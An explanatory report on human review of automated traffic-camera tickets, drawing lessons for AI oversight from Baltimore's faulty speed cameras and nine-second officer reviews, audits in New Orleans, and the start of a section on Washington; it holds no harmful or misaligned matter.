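# Human review of automated decisions: lessons from traffic cameras for AI

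## How a camera ticket is made and where people check it

Traffic enforcement cameras detect and photograph vehicles that appear to break a traffic rule, so that a public body can mail a fine without a police officer at the roadside. Most enforce speed limits or red lights. Others monitor bus lanes, and newer ones check for drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. Some programs are very large. New York City's 2,277 speed cameras led to 5.9 million tickets in 2023, according to the New York City Department of Transportation's own *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (2024). In Maryland, the Department of Legislative Services' *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) counted more than 2.5 million tickets in one fiscal year.

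As a safeguard, many of these programs require a person to review what the machine produced and approve it before a fine goes out. Policies on artificial intelligence now often rely on the same safeguard. Camera programs have used it for decades under scrutiny from auditors, judges and motorists, and have left a public record of how well it works.

The agency is the public body that runs a camera program and issues the fines in its own name. The vendor is the company that supplies and operates the cameras. A candidate violation is an event that the camera system has flagged but nobody has yet approved as a ticket. The reviewer is the person, usually a police officer or agency employee, whose approval turns a candidate violation into a ticket.

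### What cameras do for road safety

Most of the evidence suggests that cameras prevent crashes, though that is a separate question from whether reviewers catch mistakes. The most careful recent study is *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025), by Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck. New York switched on some 2,000 cameras at different times between 2014 and 2023, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison of the change in crashes where a camera had started working with the change over the same period where none had. Over the seven months after a camera arrived, collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16%. The data cover only crashes reported to the police. New York's cameras stand only in school zones, so the Rutgers School of Criminal Justice cautions that cameras elsewhere may work differently.

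Other estimates show smaller reductions. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports a 14% drop in crashes across more than 1,800 cameras between 2019 and 2021. An older systematic review, *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, found reductions in every study it covered but gave no overall figure because the studies were too uneven. Red-light cameras have a more mixed record. They reduce right-angle crashes and injuries but may increase rear-end collisions because drivers brake harder. A camera can slow traffic even if some of its tickets go to people who did nothing wrong.

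### From the sensor to the mailbox

Suppose a car passes a New York school at 38 miles per hour on a street with a limit of 25. Radar measures its speed. State law allows a ticket only when a car is more than 10 miles per hour over the limit, so the enforcement threshold (the measured value at which an event becomes eligible for a ticket) is in practice 36. At 38, the car exceeds it, so the system takes pictures. Maryland's margin is 12 miles per hour. Chicago's red-light cameras use radar connected to the traffic signal to detect vehicles that enter the intersection after the light has turned red, according to the Chicago Department of Transportation's *Red Light Camera Enforcement*.

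No person acts at this first step, but someone has already entered the camera's location, its operating hours and the street's speed limit. A wrong entry, called a configuration error, causes the same mistake in many tickets.

The pictures come next, and they limit what anyone later in the process can notice. Maryland's speed-camera statute, Maryland Code's *§ 21-809*, requires at least two time-stamped images of the vehicle that include the same stationary object, plus one clear view of the whole license plate. The stationary object lets a reviewer check the radar. A car at 38 miles per hour covers about 56 feet in a second, so two images taken half a second apart should show it about 28 feet further past a lamppost, for example. If the car has not moved, the speed reading is false. The reading usually appears in a data bar, a strip printed on the image; for work-zone cameras, the Maryland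 Code (2013) required one with the speed, date and time. A reviewer has to compare the pictures to check the speed, because the data bar only repeats the machine's conclusion.

In many programs the vendor's staff see the images first. New York's vendor, Verra, rejects events that fall into any of nearly 100 categories the city has defined, including fire engines, unreadable plates and missing plates. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera Program* (2024) found that Verra rejected 36.6% of all events in 2022. City technicians reviewed the rest but had no access to the images of rejected events, which Verra deleted after 45 days. NYC DOT writes that a trained technician reviews every violation, but this is true only of the events Verra passes on.

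The vendor's staff can therefore make two kinds of mistake. If they throw out a good case (the auditors found a postal vehicle that Verra had classed as an emergency vehicle), a speeding driver gets no ticket and the agency never learns of it. The agency's reviewer is the next person who can stop a bad case that they let through. Maryland's rule for work zones, *Processing of Images and Citations* in the Code of Maryland Regulations, limits contractor employees to an initial review to eliminate images that will not lead to a ticket.

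To identify the car's registered owner, the vendor or the agency sends the plate number to the state's motor vehicle department, which returns the owner's name and a description of the vehicle. In New York, the plate, make and model must all match before a ticket can go out. This check catches many misread plates, because a misread digit usually brings back a different car, but it doesn't catch a wrong speed reading.

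Then comes the approval itself. The federal *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide*, which the US Department of Transportation published in 2023, sets out what the person at the screen should verify:

- the camera had authority to operate at that place and time, and the recorded location, lane and date are correct;
- only one vehicle was in the detection zone when the device measured the speed;
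- all the photographs show the same vehicle, with a legible plate;
- the speed was above the enforcement threshold, and values such as the distance to the vehicle are plausible and fit the pictures;
- the operator's log supports the rest.

Reviewers cannot settle the first or last item from a photograph of a car. A reviewer who sees only images and a data bar has to take the speed limit, the timetable and the state of the equipment on trust. Some jurisdictions require two people to review each candidate violation and send disagreements to a supervisor. The federal *Guide* also advises agencies to record the reason for every rejection, so that a supervisor can trace a run of bad readings to a faulty device or a badly trained operator.

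In Maryland, a reviewer approves a ticket by signing a statement that, based on inspection of the images, the vehicle was breaking the law. For years only law enforcement officers could sign, but a 2025 act allowed technicians to sign too and required both groups to complete training (BillTrack50, 2025). A court may accept this sworn certificate as evidence without hearing from the person who operated the camera, so in a contested case the reviewer's inspection partly replaces a witness.

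The agency mails a ticket that shows the recorded image, the place, the time and the amount due. In Maryland, the agency mails it within two weeks of the event if the vehicle is registered in the state. Many programs also put the pictures or video online.

### Who is liable, and why few people object

In most American programs, the ticket goes to the registered owner, regardless of who was driving. New York's cameras don't photograph the driver. Owner liability makes the work faster because nobody has to identify a face through a windshield. The federal *Guide* cites jurisdictions with driver liability that dismissed up to 20% of recorded violations because the driver in the photograph and the registered owner were of different genders.

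Legislatures hold owners responsible for what other drivers may have done, and in return have kept the penalty light and civil, close to that for a parking ticket. New York charges $50, with no points on the license and no effect on insurance. A police officer's speeding summons there starts at $90 plus an $88 surcharge and brings at least four points. Maryland charged a flat $40 until October 2025 and now charges between $40 and $425 depending on speed. Maryland owners can defend themselves by showing that the car had been stolen or that someone else was driving, though the second defense requires a sworn letter sent by certified mail.

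New York owners contested only about 3% of their tickets in 2022 and 2023. Part of the reason is that the fines are small. Avoiding a $40 or $50 fine may not be worth a morning's work, and the City of Baltimore's *Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System (ATVES)* warns that those who lose in court may also have to pay court costs. Maryland also treats owners who neither pay nor object in time as having admitted liability. Still, most New York owners don't contest their tickets even though they can do so online or by mail, which takes little time, and many of them presumably know that the car was speeding.

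Hearings are a poor way to count mistakes because so few tickets reach one. New York's administrative judges decided 138,970 contested tickets in 2023 and found the owner not guilty in 14% of them. NYC DOT compares the dismissals with all tickets issued and concludes that 99.7% were "found guilty either by plea or adjudication". That figure counts everyone who stayed silent as having agreed. Maryland's payment data suggest that this is wrong, because the state's evaluators found more than 1.3 million unpaid tickets in their sample, and people who ignore a ticket have not confirmed that it was correct. The 14% does not measure the error rate either, because people with a good defense are more likely to ask for a hearing. If owners seldom complain, no one examines the evidence for most tickets again after the reviewer approves them.

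### When review is meaningful

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reject the machine's output, and does reject it when it is wrong. If the reviewer lacks any of these four, the review is nominal. The ticket still carries a signature, but the signature adds little to what the machine had already determined.

Information means evidence that could show the machine is wrong, such as the second photograph with the lamppost in it. Competence means knowing how to read that evidence and how the device tends to fail. Maryland's statute provides for both by prescribing the images and defining the necessary training as enough "to ensure competency in the inspection and interpretation of the recorded images". It also provides for authority, because no ticket may go out without the signed statement. That authority can mean little in practice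 if a supervisor treats rejections as a nuisance or if the program needs the revenue. The way the agency pays the vendor also affects it.

The same statute sets a deadline for mailing tickets but no minimum time for reviewing them. Because there are so many tickets, review time is the condition most exposed to pressure. If New York's technicians spent thirty seconds on each of the 5.9 million tickets of 2023, the work would take about 49,000 hours, or the full working year of more than two dozen people. At five seconds each, it would take about 8,000 hours, so an agency short of staff would be tempted to shorten the reviews.

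A reviewer can have all four and still approve errors, because people who check a mostly reliable machine tend to accept its output. The definition therefore also covers whether the reviewer rejects wrong items, which can be measured. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* (2026) describes transit agencies in New York and California that ticketed legally parked cars, although the agencies said staff had reviewed the cases.

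### The arithmetic of missed errors

Call the number of candidate violations that reach reviewers N, and the share of them that are wrong p. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong items that reviewers reject. The number of wrong tickets that go out is then

N · p · (1 − c).

With N = 100,000 items, an error rate of p = 5% and a catch rate of c = 40%, reviewers stop 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong items, and 3,000 people receive a ticket they should not have. Reviewers also reject some correct items. If they reject 2% of the 95,000 correct items, or 1,900, the agency issues 96,100 tickets, of which about 3.1% are wrong. Halving the machine's errors would cut the number of wrong tickets to 1,500. To get the same result from the reviewers, the agency would have to raise their catch rate from 40% to 70%.

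Agencies rarely publish a catch rate. What they can easily publish is the rejection rate, the share of all candidate violations that reviewers turn down, rightly or wrongly. In the example it is 3,900 out of 100,000, or 3.9%. If f is the share of correct items that reviewers reject by mistake, the rejection rate equals p·c + (1 − p)·f. That is one known number and three unknowns, and very different reviewers can produce it:

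| Share of items wrong (p) | Catch rate (c) | Correct items rejected (f) | Rejection rate | Wrong tickets issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 5,000 |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 3.9% | 3,000 |
| 5% | 78% | 0% | 3.9% | 1,100 |
| 3.9% | 100% | 0% | 3.9% | 0 |

An outsider who saw only the rejection rate could not distinguish the reviewers in the top row, who catch nothing and discard good cases at random, from those in the bottom row, who are perfect.

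Data from real programs show how little one can learn from the figure. Maryland's evaluators found that agencies dismissed less than 4% of recorded violations, close to the worked example, for reasons that ranged from equipment errors to emergency vehicles. In New York, 45% of camera events were rejected in 2023, up from about 10% when the program began. The increase came from drivers covering, faking or removing their plates, not from stricter review by technicians. These plate problems accounted for 65% of the rejections, and a car with no plate may well have been speeding.

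Estimating a catch rate requires finding the wrong items independently of the reviewers, for instance by checking a random sample of approved tickets against better evidence or by slipping known errors into the queue. Counting the errors that agencies themselves report is not enough. The Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission's *Speed Monitoring Systems Annual Report FY 2025* (2025) lists 1,095 "erroneous" tickets for Charles County, out of 30,136 issued, and 1,243 for the small town of Cheverly, out of 73,855. Baltimore City issued 577,069 and reported none, which could mean either that its cameras made no errors or that it never looked for them.

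## Baltimore: false speed readings approved in about nine seconds

Baltimore had one of the largest speed-camera programs in the United States until April 2013, when the city shut it down because of wrong tickets. Its vendor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, had run the cameras from the fall of 2009 to the end of 2012, when there were 83 of them. In fiscal year 2012, the city issued roughly 700,000 speed tickets at $40 each. Xerox's staff were supposed to weed out bad cases, and state law then required a police officer to approve every ticket, but false speed readings got past both reviews.

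### How a newspaper found the errors

Two Baltimore Sun reporters, Luke Broadwater and Scott Calvert, discovered the problem in 2012. Broadwater told IRE, an association of investigative journalists, that they had expected to find mainly outsourcing and a lack of oversight.

Each ticket carried two time-stamped photographs. The reporters used clear markings on the pavement to measure how far the car had moved between photographs, divided the distance by the time, and compared the result with the speed on the ticket. They found false readings at seven cameras this way (Broadwater and Calvert, 2012, *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*).

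The city ticketed Daniel Doty's Mazda wagon for going 38 miles per hour in a 25 zone, an error that was visible without any measuring. *City issued speed camera ticket to motionless car* (Calvert, 2012) reported that both photographs showed the car idling at a red light with its brake lights on. In a three-second video clip, traffic passed on the cross street while the Mazda stood still. The city dismissed the ticket at Doty's hearing on December 14, 2012. Doty said the court declined to watch the video, according to WTOP's *Baltimore speed cam cites a stopped car* (2012).

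City officials said throughout 2012 that less than a quarter of one percent of tickets were wrong. Mayor Stephanie Rawlings-Blake defended the program with a comparison that has no bearing on accuracy, pointing out that Washington's cameras took in about three times as much money, according to Claims Journal's *Councilman Wants Review of Baltimore Speed Cameras* (2012).

On the day of Doty's hearing, Xerox told a mayoral task force that it had found an error rate of 5.2% at five cameras and had taken them offline. It put the rate at the remaining cameras below 0.5%. Those five cameras had generated at least 15,000 tickets, so that error rate would mean about 780 wrong tickets. The city's transportation director, Khalil Zaied, said the city would void or refund about 350. The two figures may cover different periods.

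Baltimore also had configuration errors. Earlier in 2012 the city canceled more than 1,000 fines because one camera's tickets showed the wrong location, CBS News reported. At a camera on Cold Spring Lane, the speed limit appeared as 30 miles per hour instead of 25, and the city had to void about 6,000 tickets, according to The Recycler's *Xerox traffic cameras issue incorrect speeding tickets* (2013). The recorded speeds did not exceed 30 by Maryland's 12-mile-per-hour margin. A reviewer with the speed and the limit on the screen could have seen this by subtracting.

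### What the photographs could have told a reviewer

Xerox attributed the false readings to "radar effects". The city's inspector general later explained what the company meant in a 2014 report. TheNewspaper.com, a website that campaigns against traffic cameras, quotes the report at length in *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight* (2014). The large, flat backs of trucks, combined with the angle of some cameras, made the radar register speeds far above the trucks' real ones. The equipment also produced speeds for cars standing still at red lights when several vehicles or cross traffic were in view.

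A Xerox vice president, Allen Shutt, told the task force that the company was confident there were "no errors in the radar reading itself". Even if the radar had correctly measured another vehicle, the ticket would still have gone to the wrong owner.

Both faults are visible in a pair of photographs. A truck whose speed reading is far too high will have moved too short a distance between them to match it, and a stopped car will not have moved at all. Shutt argued that the average person could not work out a car's speed from the images with a tape measure. The Sun's reporters had done essentially that, and city officials said they had recently adopted a similar check for suspicious tickets.

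Smaller errors are harder to spot. If a car is going 33 mph and the radar records 38, the difference over half a second is less than four feet, which few people could judge by eye on a street without markings. The city considered painting lines on the road near its cameras to help with this. But some of the errors that embarrassed Baltimore could be seen without such precision. Xerox's Mark Talbot conceded to ITS International, a trade magazine, that staff "should have" identified some of the anomalies in the images, and that the company had retrained some employees who had processed tickets poorly. He still put the problems at less than 0.5% of tickets under the contract.

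### Four months under Brekford

The city had put the contract out to bid in 2012 and chosen Brekford, a smaller Maryland company with less experience. In December the mayor's chief of staff, Alexander Sanchez, suggested keeping Xerox longer and warned of "the program going dark because Brekford isn't ready". Transportation officials rejected the idea, and Brekford took over on January 1, 2013.

Sanchez's warning proved correct, though the inspector general later accused him of using his office to help Xerox. Baltimore Brew's *Mayor's ex-chief of staff accused of improper relationship with City Hall lobbyist* (2014) notes that the inspector general cited no violation of ethics or procurement law and found no financial gain. In *What's behind those accusations against the mayor's ex-aide?*, Reutter (2014) objected that this part of the report distracted from the larger question of how transportation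 officials came to pick a company with so little speed camera experience.

A city council committee later reviewed 38,101 documents to establish what happened next, and TheNewspaper.com's *Baltimore, Maryland Looks To Revive Traffic Cameras* (2015) quotes its findings. The city had paid millions of dollars for Xerox's equipment, but Brekford could not run it without Xerox's proprietary software, and Xerox had no interest in helping a competitor. Word came down that the city was "losing a million dollars a month" while the cameras were not fully running.

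Some of the tickets Brekford then issued had no time stamps. Reviewers need the time between two photographs to calculate a speed from them, so they lost their only independent check on those tickets. City officials also discussed a bonus that Brekford could have earned even in a month with up to 250 wrong tickets.

The city shut the cameras down in April 2013. It refunded more than 3,000 drivers, according to McCorkell of CBS News, and in December it paid Brekford $600,000 to end the five-year contract early. By Reutter's count, the affair had cost taxpayers at least $30 million by the end of 2014 in lost revenue, consultants' fees and settlements with vendors.

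### The URS audit

In February 2013 the city hired URS, an engineering consultancy, for $278,000, partly to check how accurate the cameras had been under Xerox. URS delivered its findings that April, and city officials say they shut the program down within a week of reviewing them. The city did not publish the audit, and the error rate became public only in January 2014, when Broadwater and Calvert (2014), in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*, reported it from a copy they had obtained.

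URS examined nearly 1,000 tickets from one day in 2012, at 37 of the 83 cameras. TheNewspaper.com's *Maryland: Audit Finds Thousands Of Inaccurate Speed Camera Citations* (2014), the fullest account of the method, gives the exact number as 933 and says URS took the first 26 tickets that each camera produced after May 15, 2012. For each ticket, URS compared the recorded speed with the distance the vehicle had traveled between the two photographs, much as the reporters had done.

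URS could vouch for about 64% of the tickets (about 595). It judged 10.6% (about 99) to be wrong and another 25.6% (about 239) questionable. The likely causes it listed included photographs showing several vehicles, tickets for the wrong vehicle and badly positioned cameras.

The errors were very unevenly spread across cameras. Twelve cameras had none, while 13 had error rates of 10% or more. The worst camera, on Loch Raven Boulevard, had an error rate of 58%, but the sample included only 26 tickets per camera, so this means about 15 wrong tickets. The next four had rates of 45%, 35%, 31% and 27%. These five cameras account for about half of the wrong tickets in the sample. None of them was among the cameras Xerox had taken offline in December 2012 for high error rates, which suggests that the company's review had missed some of the worst.

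If the city's figure of a quarter of one percent had been right, a sample of 933 tickets should have contained two or three wrong ones. URS found about 99, or 10.6%, far too many to be explained by chance in the sampling. All the sampled tickets had passed Xerox's screening and a police officer's approval, so the 10.6% includes only errors that both reviews missed. This figure is not enough to calculate what share of errors the reviewers caught, because URS did not examine the candidate violations they had rejected.

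The Sun used the audit to estimate the harm for a whole year:

700,000 tickets × 10% × $40 = $2.8 million.

That would be 70,000 wrong tickets, a figure that is credible only as an order of magnitude. For a simple random sample of 933 tickets, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. But tickets from the same camera share an angle, a street and traffic, so 26 of them provide much less information than 26 tickets from all over the city. A rough calculation that uses the rates reported in the press and treats the 37 cameras as the sample gives a margin of about four points. The error rate could then be anywhere from 6% to 15%, or 42,000 to 105,000 wrong tickets a year.

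Even this range assumes that URS chose the cameras at random and that the day was typical. URS also took about the same number of tickets from each camera, although busy cameras issue far more than quiet ones. The citywide rate was therefore higher than 10.6% if the faulty cameras stood on busy streets, and lower if they stood on quiet ones. Any questionable tickets that were wrong would also raise the estimate.

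The city replied the day after the story appeared. Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called the audit "inconclusive" and cited a passage saying that it did not reflect final conclusions. The statement also denied that the city had tried to keep the public uninformed, since it had taken the program offline, voided wrong tickets and issued refunds. The city was partly right, because one day's tickets could not establish the exact error rate. But the audit also gave the city no grounds for claiming a rate below a quarter of one percent, a figure it had left uncorrected for nine months.

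According to an editorial in The Washington Times (2014), the mayor also objected that URS was not "sufficiently qualified" to test the cameras. That same month, the city had agreed to pay URS another $237,000 to monitor its speed and red-light cameras.

A settlement with Xerox helps explain the secrecy. The city had agreed to pay the company $2.3 million for invoices from late 2012 and to keep confidential any documents about either side's internal analysis of the dispute. The city solicitor, George Nilson, said releasing the audit would breach this agreement and expose the city to legal risk. He also said the audit had "figured prominently" in concluding the settlement. The city had therefore used evidence of wrong tickets to negotiate with its vendor, while the drivers who had paid those tickets could not see it. The city's spending board did not approve the settlement, and the comptroller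 said it should have come before the board.

### Nine seconds a ticket

The inspector general, Robert Pearre, published his evaluation of the program in December 2014. It contains the best-known figure from the whole affair. Vendors sent the police about 2,500 tickets a day, and two officers spent about three hours each on reviewing them:

(2 officers × 3 hours × 3,600 seconds) ÷ 2,500 tickets = 8.6 seconds per ticket.

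Pearre rounded this to nine seconds and called it "an inadequate amount of time to properly review and approve a citation".

The figure of about nine seconds is an average that Pearre calculated from the workload; nobody timed the officers. The evidence behind it was also incomplete, because the police refused interviews, the transportation department released no documents until October, Brekford did not cooperate and Xerox gave only cursory answers. When investigators asked three city departments how much money the cameras had brought in, the answers were $114 million, $107 million and $65 million.

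Other accounts nevertheless describe similarly quick reviews. In December 2012 the Police Department said that a single officer typically reviewed 1,000 to 1,200 tickets a day, close to the 1,250 that Pearre's figures imply. Zaied said at the time that it made no sense for an officer to review three to five tickets a minute, or one every 12 to 20 seconds. The council committee, which reported in June 2015, put the time at six to nine seconds a ticket. Its chairman, Jim Kraft, told the radio station WYPR that the officers did this work on overtime, after shifts of eight to ten hours (Burns, *Report Finds Incompetence Doomed City Speed Camera Program*).

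An officer had an average of nine seconds to read the plate, look at two photographs, check the speed and decide whether the evidence was consistent. Playing a three-second video clip would have taken a third of that time. Doty's ticket suggests that officers did not pass clear cases quickly to leave more time for odd ones, since anyone who looked at the brake lights and the red signal had reason to question it. Giving every ticket thirty seconds would have taken almost 21 officer-hours a day instead of six.

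More review time might not have been enough on its own. Kraft said that nobody in charge was qualified to run the program, and read from emails in which a transportation employee told a supervisor, "I don't know how to do this job", and asked to go back to his regular work. The supervisor replied that there was no one else to send. The emails are about the staff who ran the program, so they are weaker evidence about the police officers who signed the tickets, but it is hard to see who could have taught those officers how the radar tended to fail.

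Per-ticket payment also discouraged careful screening. Under this kind of contract, which both Xerox and Brekford had, the vendor earns a fee or a share of the fine for each ticket issued or paid, so Xerox gave up income whenever its staff rejected a candidate violation. Pearre found that this arrangement, which critics call a bounty system, gave vendors an incentive to raise the number of tickets and could put revenue ahead of quality control. He did not show that anyone passed a bad ticket on purpose. The incentive mattered more because the police had so little time that only the vendor's staff could have looked at the images for longer.

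In 2012, Zaied responded to criticism of the review by planning another layer, with transportation officials checking some of the tickets themselves. Ragina Averella, who represented the drivers' organization AAA Mid-Atlantic on the task force, had already identified the weakness of that approach, saying that numerous people looked at the tickets before the police did and wrong ones still got through.

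### Maryland's 2014 law

The scandal led to a change in state law before either city investigation had reported. The Maryland General Assembly's *Speed Monitoring Systems Reform Act of 2014* took effect on June 1 of that year. It defines an "erroneous violation" as a candidate violation, submitted by the vendor for review, that appears inaccurate because of a technical factor under the vendor's control. Examples include an image that shows "a stopped vehicle or no progression", an incorrectly measured speed, a plate that does not match the vehicle and a camera with an expired calibration certificate.

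If more than 5% of a vendor's submissions in a calendar year are erroneous, the vendor owes damages of at least half the fine for each erroneous one ($20 at the time), plus any refunds the local government has paid. This gives the vendor a reason to screen carefully. But if hurried reviewers approve erroneous submissions, those errors aren't counted, and the vendor stays under 5%.

The act made several other changes:

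- A law enforcement officer had to swear to the certificate that serves as evidence in court, where previously any agent or employee of the agency could do so.
- Each local government had to appoint a person to review a ticket at the owner's request and void it if it was erroneous. This person may not work for the vendor or have taken part in the original review.
- The local government, not the vendor, had to select the independent laboratory that calibrates the cameras each year.
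- The state had to publish an annual report listing the tickets issued and voided for each camera.

The act also widened Maryland's ban on paying contractors per ticket. The ban already covered contractors who "operate" a speed-camera system, and the act extended it to those who operate one in any manner or merely process tickets. Local governments had until June 2017 to make existing contracts comply. The act set no rule on how long a reviewer should take.

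### The program since 2017

Baltimore restarted its camera program in July 2017 under new contracts. American Traffic Solutions took over the speed cameras, and Conduent, the new name of the Xerox business that had run the old program, took the red-light cameras. The city chose MRA Digital for calibration, the company that had certified the faulty Xerox cameras as accurate, according to TheNewspaper.com's *Baltimore, Maryland Restarts Faulty Traffic Camera System* (2017).

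The new procedure has three stages of review. The vendor checks the candidate violation, a transportation employee or police officer checks it again, and a different police officer gives the final approval. The Baltimore Department of Audits tested this procedure after the first ten months. Its *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System* (2018) found a case in which one officer did both the second and third reviews. "There was no true oversight", the auditors wrote. The transportation department accepted the finding and told its vendors to prevent this from happening again.

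The auditors also found that the department kept no reports on erroneous violations, so it could not tell whether the vendor had exceeded the 5% limit and owed damages. The department disputed this and gave an error rate of 2.9%, based on 24,226 rejections by its staff and the police, plus 11 errors found by its ombudsman, out of 810,606 violations. That is a rejection rate, and it may include rejections that were not the vendor's fault. The auditors were not persuaded, and noted that the department had originally told them it did not keep such records.

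They could not assess the speed cameras' performance either. The contract called for annual calibration checks from July 2017, but the first took place in July 2018, after the period the audit covered.

Today the vendor runs a daily self-test on each camera, the transportation department checks the results, and an outside company audits the cameras once a year. Owners can email an ombudsman to ask for a review without going to court. In fiscal 2025 the city had 157 speed cameras, nearly twice as many as in 2012, and 16 employees working on the program. The city collected $17.4 million in fines and paid its contractor $10.5 million, according to the Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission.

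Drivers seem to have slowed down. Fines and crashes both fell by 30% between 2021 and 2025, according to NYU's *Speed cameras across Baltimore are issuing fewer tickets*. On the Jones Falls Expressway, where the city doubled the number of cameras to four in August 2025, only 0.4% of passing cars received a ticket over the next ten months, WMAR (2026) reported.

It is harder to tell whether review has improved. The city issued 577,069 speed tickets in fiscal 2025, or about 2,300 per working day, which is not far below the 2,500 that two officers used to share. The state's annual report does not cover how long anyone spends reviewing them. The city reported no wrong tickets for all of fiscal 2025, although the ombudsman alone had found 11 in the program's first ten months.

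## New Orleans, Washington and New York: audits of the review itself

The figure of nine seconds a ticket in Baltimore was only an estimate. Auditors in three other cities examined the reviewers' work more directly. In New Orleans, they used computer records to time police officers' reviews. In Washington, they interviewed reviewers and read the training manual, and in New York, they re-examined events that the vendor had rejected. American Traffic Solutions, which was renamed Verra Mobility during the New Orleans evaluation, handled camera images in all three cities.

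### New Orleans: timing the officers

New Orleans started its program in 2007. In 2017, the peak year, the cameras recorded 641,705 candidate violations and police officers approved 402,783 of them. The vendor's staff screened every event first, watching the video in red-light cases. In speeding cases, an algorithm compared the car's movement between images with the speed reading, an automated version of the check that reporters in Baltimore did by hand. Officers working voluntary overtime then reviewed the events that passed this screening. They could see the photographs, a 12-second video and the registration record, and had to confirm the plate, the vehicle, the lane and the violation.

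Under police policy, officers should average 40 to 60 tickets an hour and never review more than 70. That is 60 to 90 seconds a ticket, with a minimum of about 51. Police and vendor staff told the evaluators that a minute was reasonable, although an experienced officer might need only 30 to 40 seconds.

The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program* (2020) used the vendor's complete event data for 2016 and 2017. The data recorded when an officer approved or rejected a ticket, but not when the officer opened it, so the report treated the time since the officer's previous decision as the time spent on each ticket. If an officer approved one ticket at 10:00:00 and another at 10:00:08, the second counted as an eight-second review.

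By this measure, officers spent 50 seconds or less on 94% of tickets across the two years. In 2017 they decided 58% in ten seconds or less, too little time to watch the video to the end. The office repeated the measurement for 2024 in a follow-up with the same title, the New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program* (2026). Very fast reviews had become more common:

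| Time between decisions | 2016 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds or less | 94% | 95% | not given |
| Under 30 seconds | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| 10 seconds or less | 47% | 58% | 68% |
| 5 seconds or less | 11% | 23% | not given |
| 3 seconds or less | 1% | 5% | 23% |

The evaluators' headline finding in 2020 was that officers reviewed 94% of tickets faster than policy allowed. This slightly overstates the data, and the evaluators called their figures a rough gauge. The policy limited how many tickets an officer reviewed in an hour, so an officer could spend 15 seconds on an easy ticket and two minutes on a hard one without breaking it. The evaluators also could not tell from a long gap whether an officer was studying a ticket or had left the desk. Because old computers loaded slowly, some officers opened tickets in several browser windows at once, and they could have looked at them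 all before approving them in quick succession. But the data contained long runs of rapid decisions, and the evaluators thought it unlikely that anyone was studying ten tickets at the same time.

An officer who spends three seconds on a ticket has no time to watch the video or compare the car with its registration. For those tickets, the police review can have added very little to the vendor's. The evaluators did not re-examine the tickets, though, and speed alone does not prove that officers missed errors. Most of the tickets were probably correct, since the vendor had already screened them.

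### Second looks at rejections only

New Orleans checked its officers' work only when they rejected a ticket. An officer had to give a reason for each rejection, and the police department's Compliance Division then reviewed the case again. Approving was therefore easier for an officer in a hurry, and a wrong approval would usually be discovered only if the driver complained. The vendor also gained from approvals, since it earned $17 or $23 for each ticket that drivers paid.

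The commander of the Traffic Division told the evaluators that he received no report on how fast individual officers worked. The vendor's online portal offered the city 62 reports, two of them on officer activity, but nobody was assigned to read the ones that staff did not need for their daily tasks.

More time would not have helped officers catch the school-zone errors, because a photograph of a car would not show that the camera was programmed with the wrong school calendar. The 20 mph limit near a school applied only at certain hours, on days when that school was open. Many of the city's charter, private and parochial schools kept their own calendars, but the city had told the vendor to program every school-zone camera with the Orleans Parish School Board's calendar. When the board's schools were open and another school was closed, the camera outside the closed school still enforced the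 lower limit.

The city usually learned of such a mistake when a driver called to complain. Staff then confirmed that the school had been closed and told the vendor to dismiss all of that camera's tickets for the day. If nobody called, the tickets stood. The dismissal letter did not mention refunds, so drivers who had already paid had to find out for themselves that they could ask for their money back. The evaluators gave no count of these tickets.

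The auditors did count the tickets that went out too late. The ordinance required the city to mail a ticket within 30 days of the violation or of identifying the owner, whichever came later, and in no case after more than 60 days. Staff at the police department, the public works department and the vendor all believed the limit was 60 days. As a result, the city issued 42,445 late tickets in 2016, about one in six, and another 1,366 in 2017. Officers could have looked up the date the vendor identified the owner, but their review did not include that check. The software already removed candidate violations from the queue after 60 days. A similar rule for the 30-day limit could have stopped the late tickets without relying on reviewers to notice them.

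### How New Orleans responded

In response to a finding that officers worked too fast, the city accepted the recommendation to add quality controls. In the same reply, it said that police had raised the minimum pace from 45 tickets an hour to 60 in May 2019 and now required 60 to 80, to shorten the queue. That left 45 to 60 seconds for each ticket. The city had a reason to want speed, because a driver who gets a ticket a month late may have collected several more in the meantime.

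In 2024 officers approved more than 300,000 tickets and decided 68% within ten seconds. If they kept to the limit of about 70 an hour, the 92% that took under 30 seconds would have filled at most 16 minutes of each hour, leaving 44 minutes for the other five or six tickets. Either officers exceeded the limit or they worked in bursts with long gaps. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General concluded that the new controls might have limited the number of tickets per hour but not the speed of each review.

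Supervisors can now see how fast each officer works, and they recheck a random selection of approved tickets, about 100 in 2024. Even if all 100 had been correct, the true error rate could have been as high as 3%, or 9,000 tickets, so a sample this small can rule out only a very bad program. The evaluators also found about 300 tickets, or one in a thousand, that the city later dismissed for reasons that suggest a mistake, such as a misread plate or no violation at all. That count includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

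The school-zone problem shrank once an employee of the public works department began collecting every school's calendar and the vendor programmed each camera separately. The arrangement is fragile because collecting the calendars was in nobody's job description and the employee had since moved to another post, though they planned to keep doing it. Schools also generally did not tell the city when they closed for bad weather. Late tickets fell to fewer than 100 in 2024.

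### Washington: which car was speeding

Washington had more layers of review than New Orleans. The city paid its vendor, American Traffic Solutions, a fixed monthly fee for each camera, so the vendor had no stake in the number of tickets. In fiscal year 2013 the program issued 666,275 tickets, most of them for speeding.

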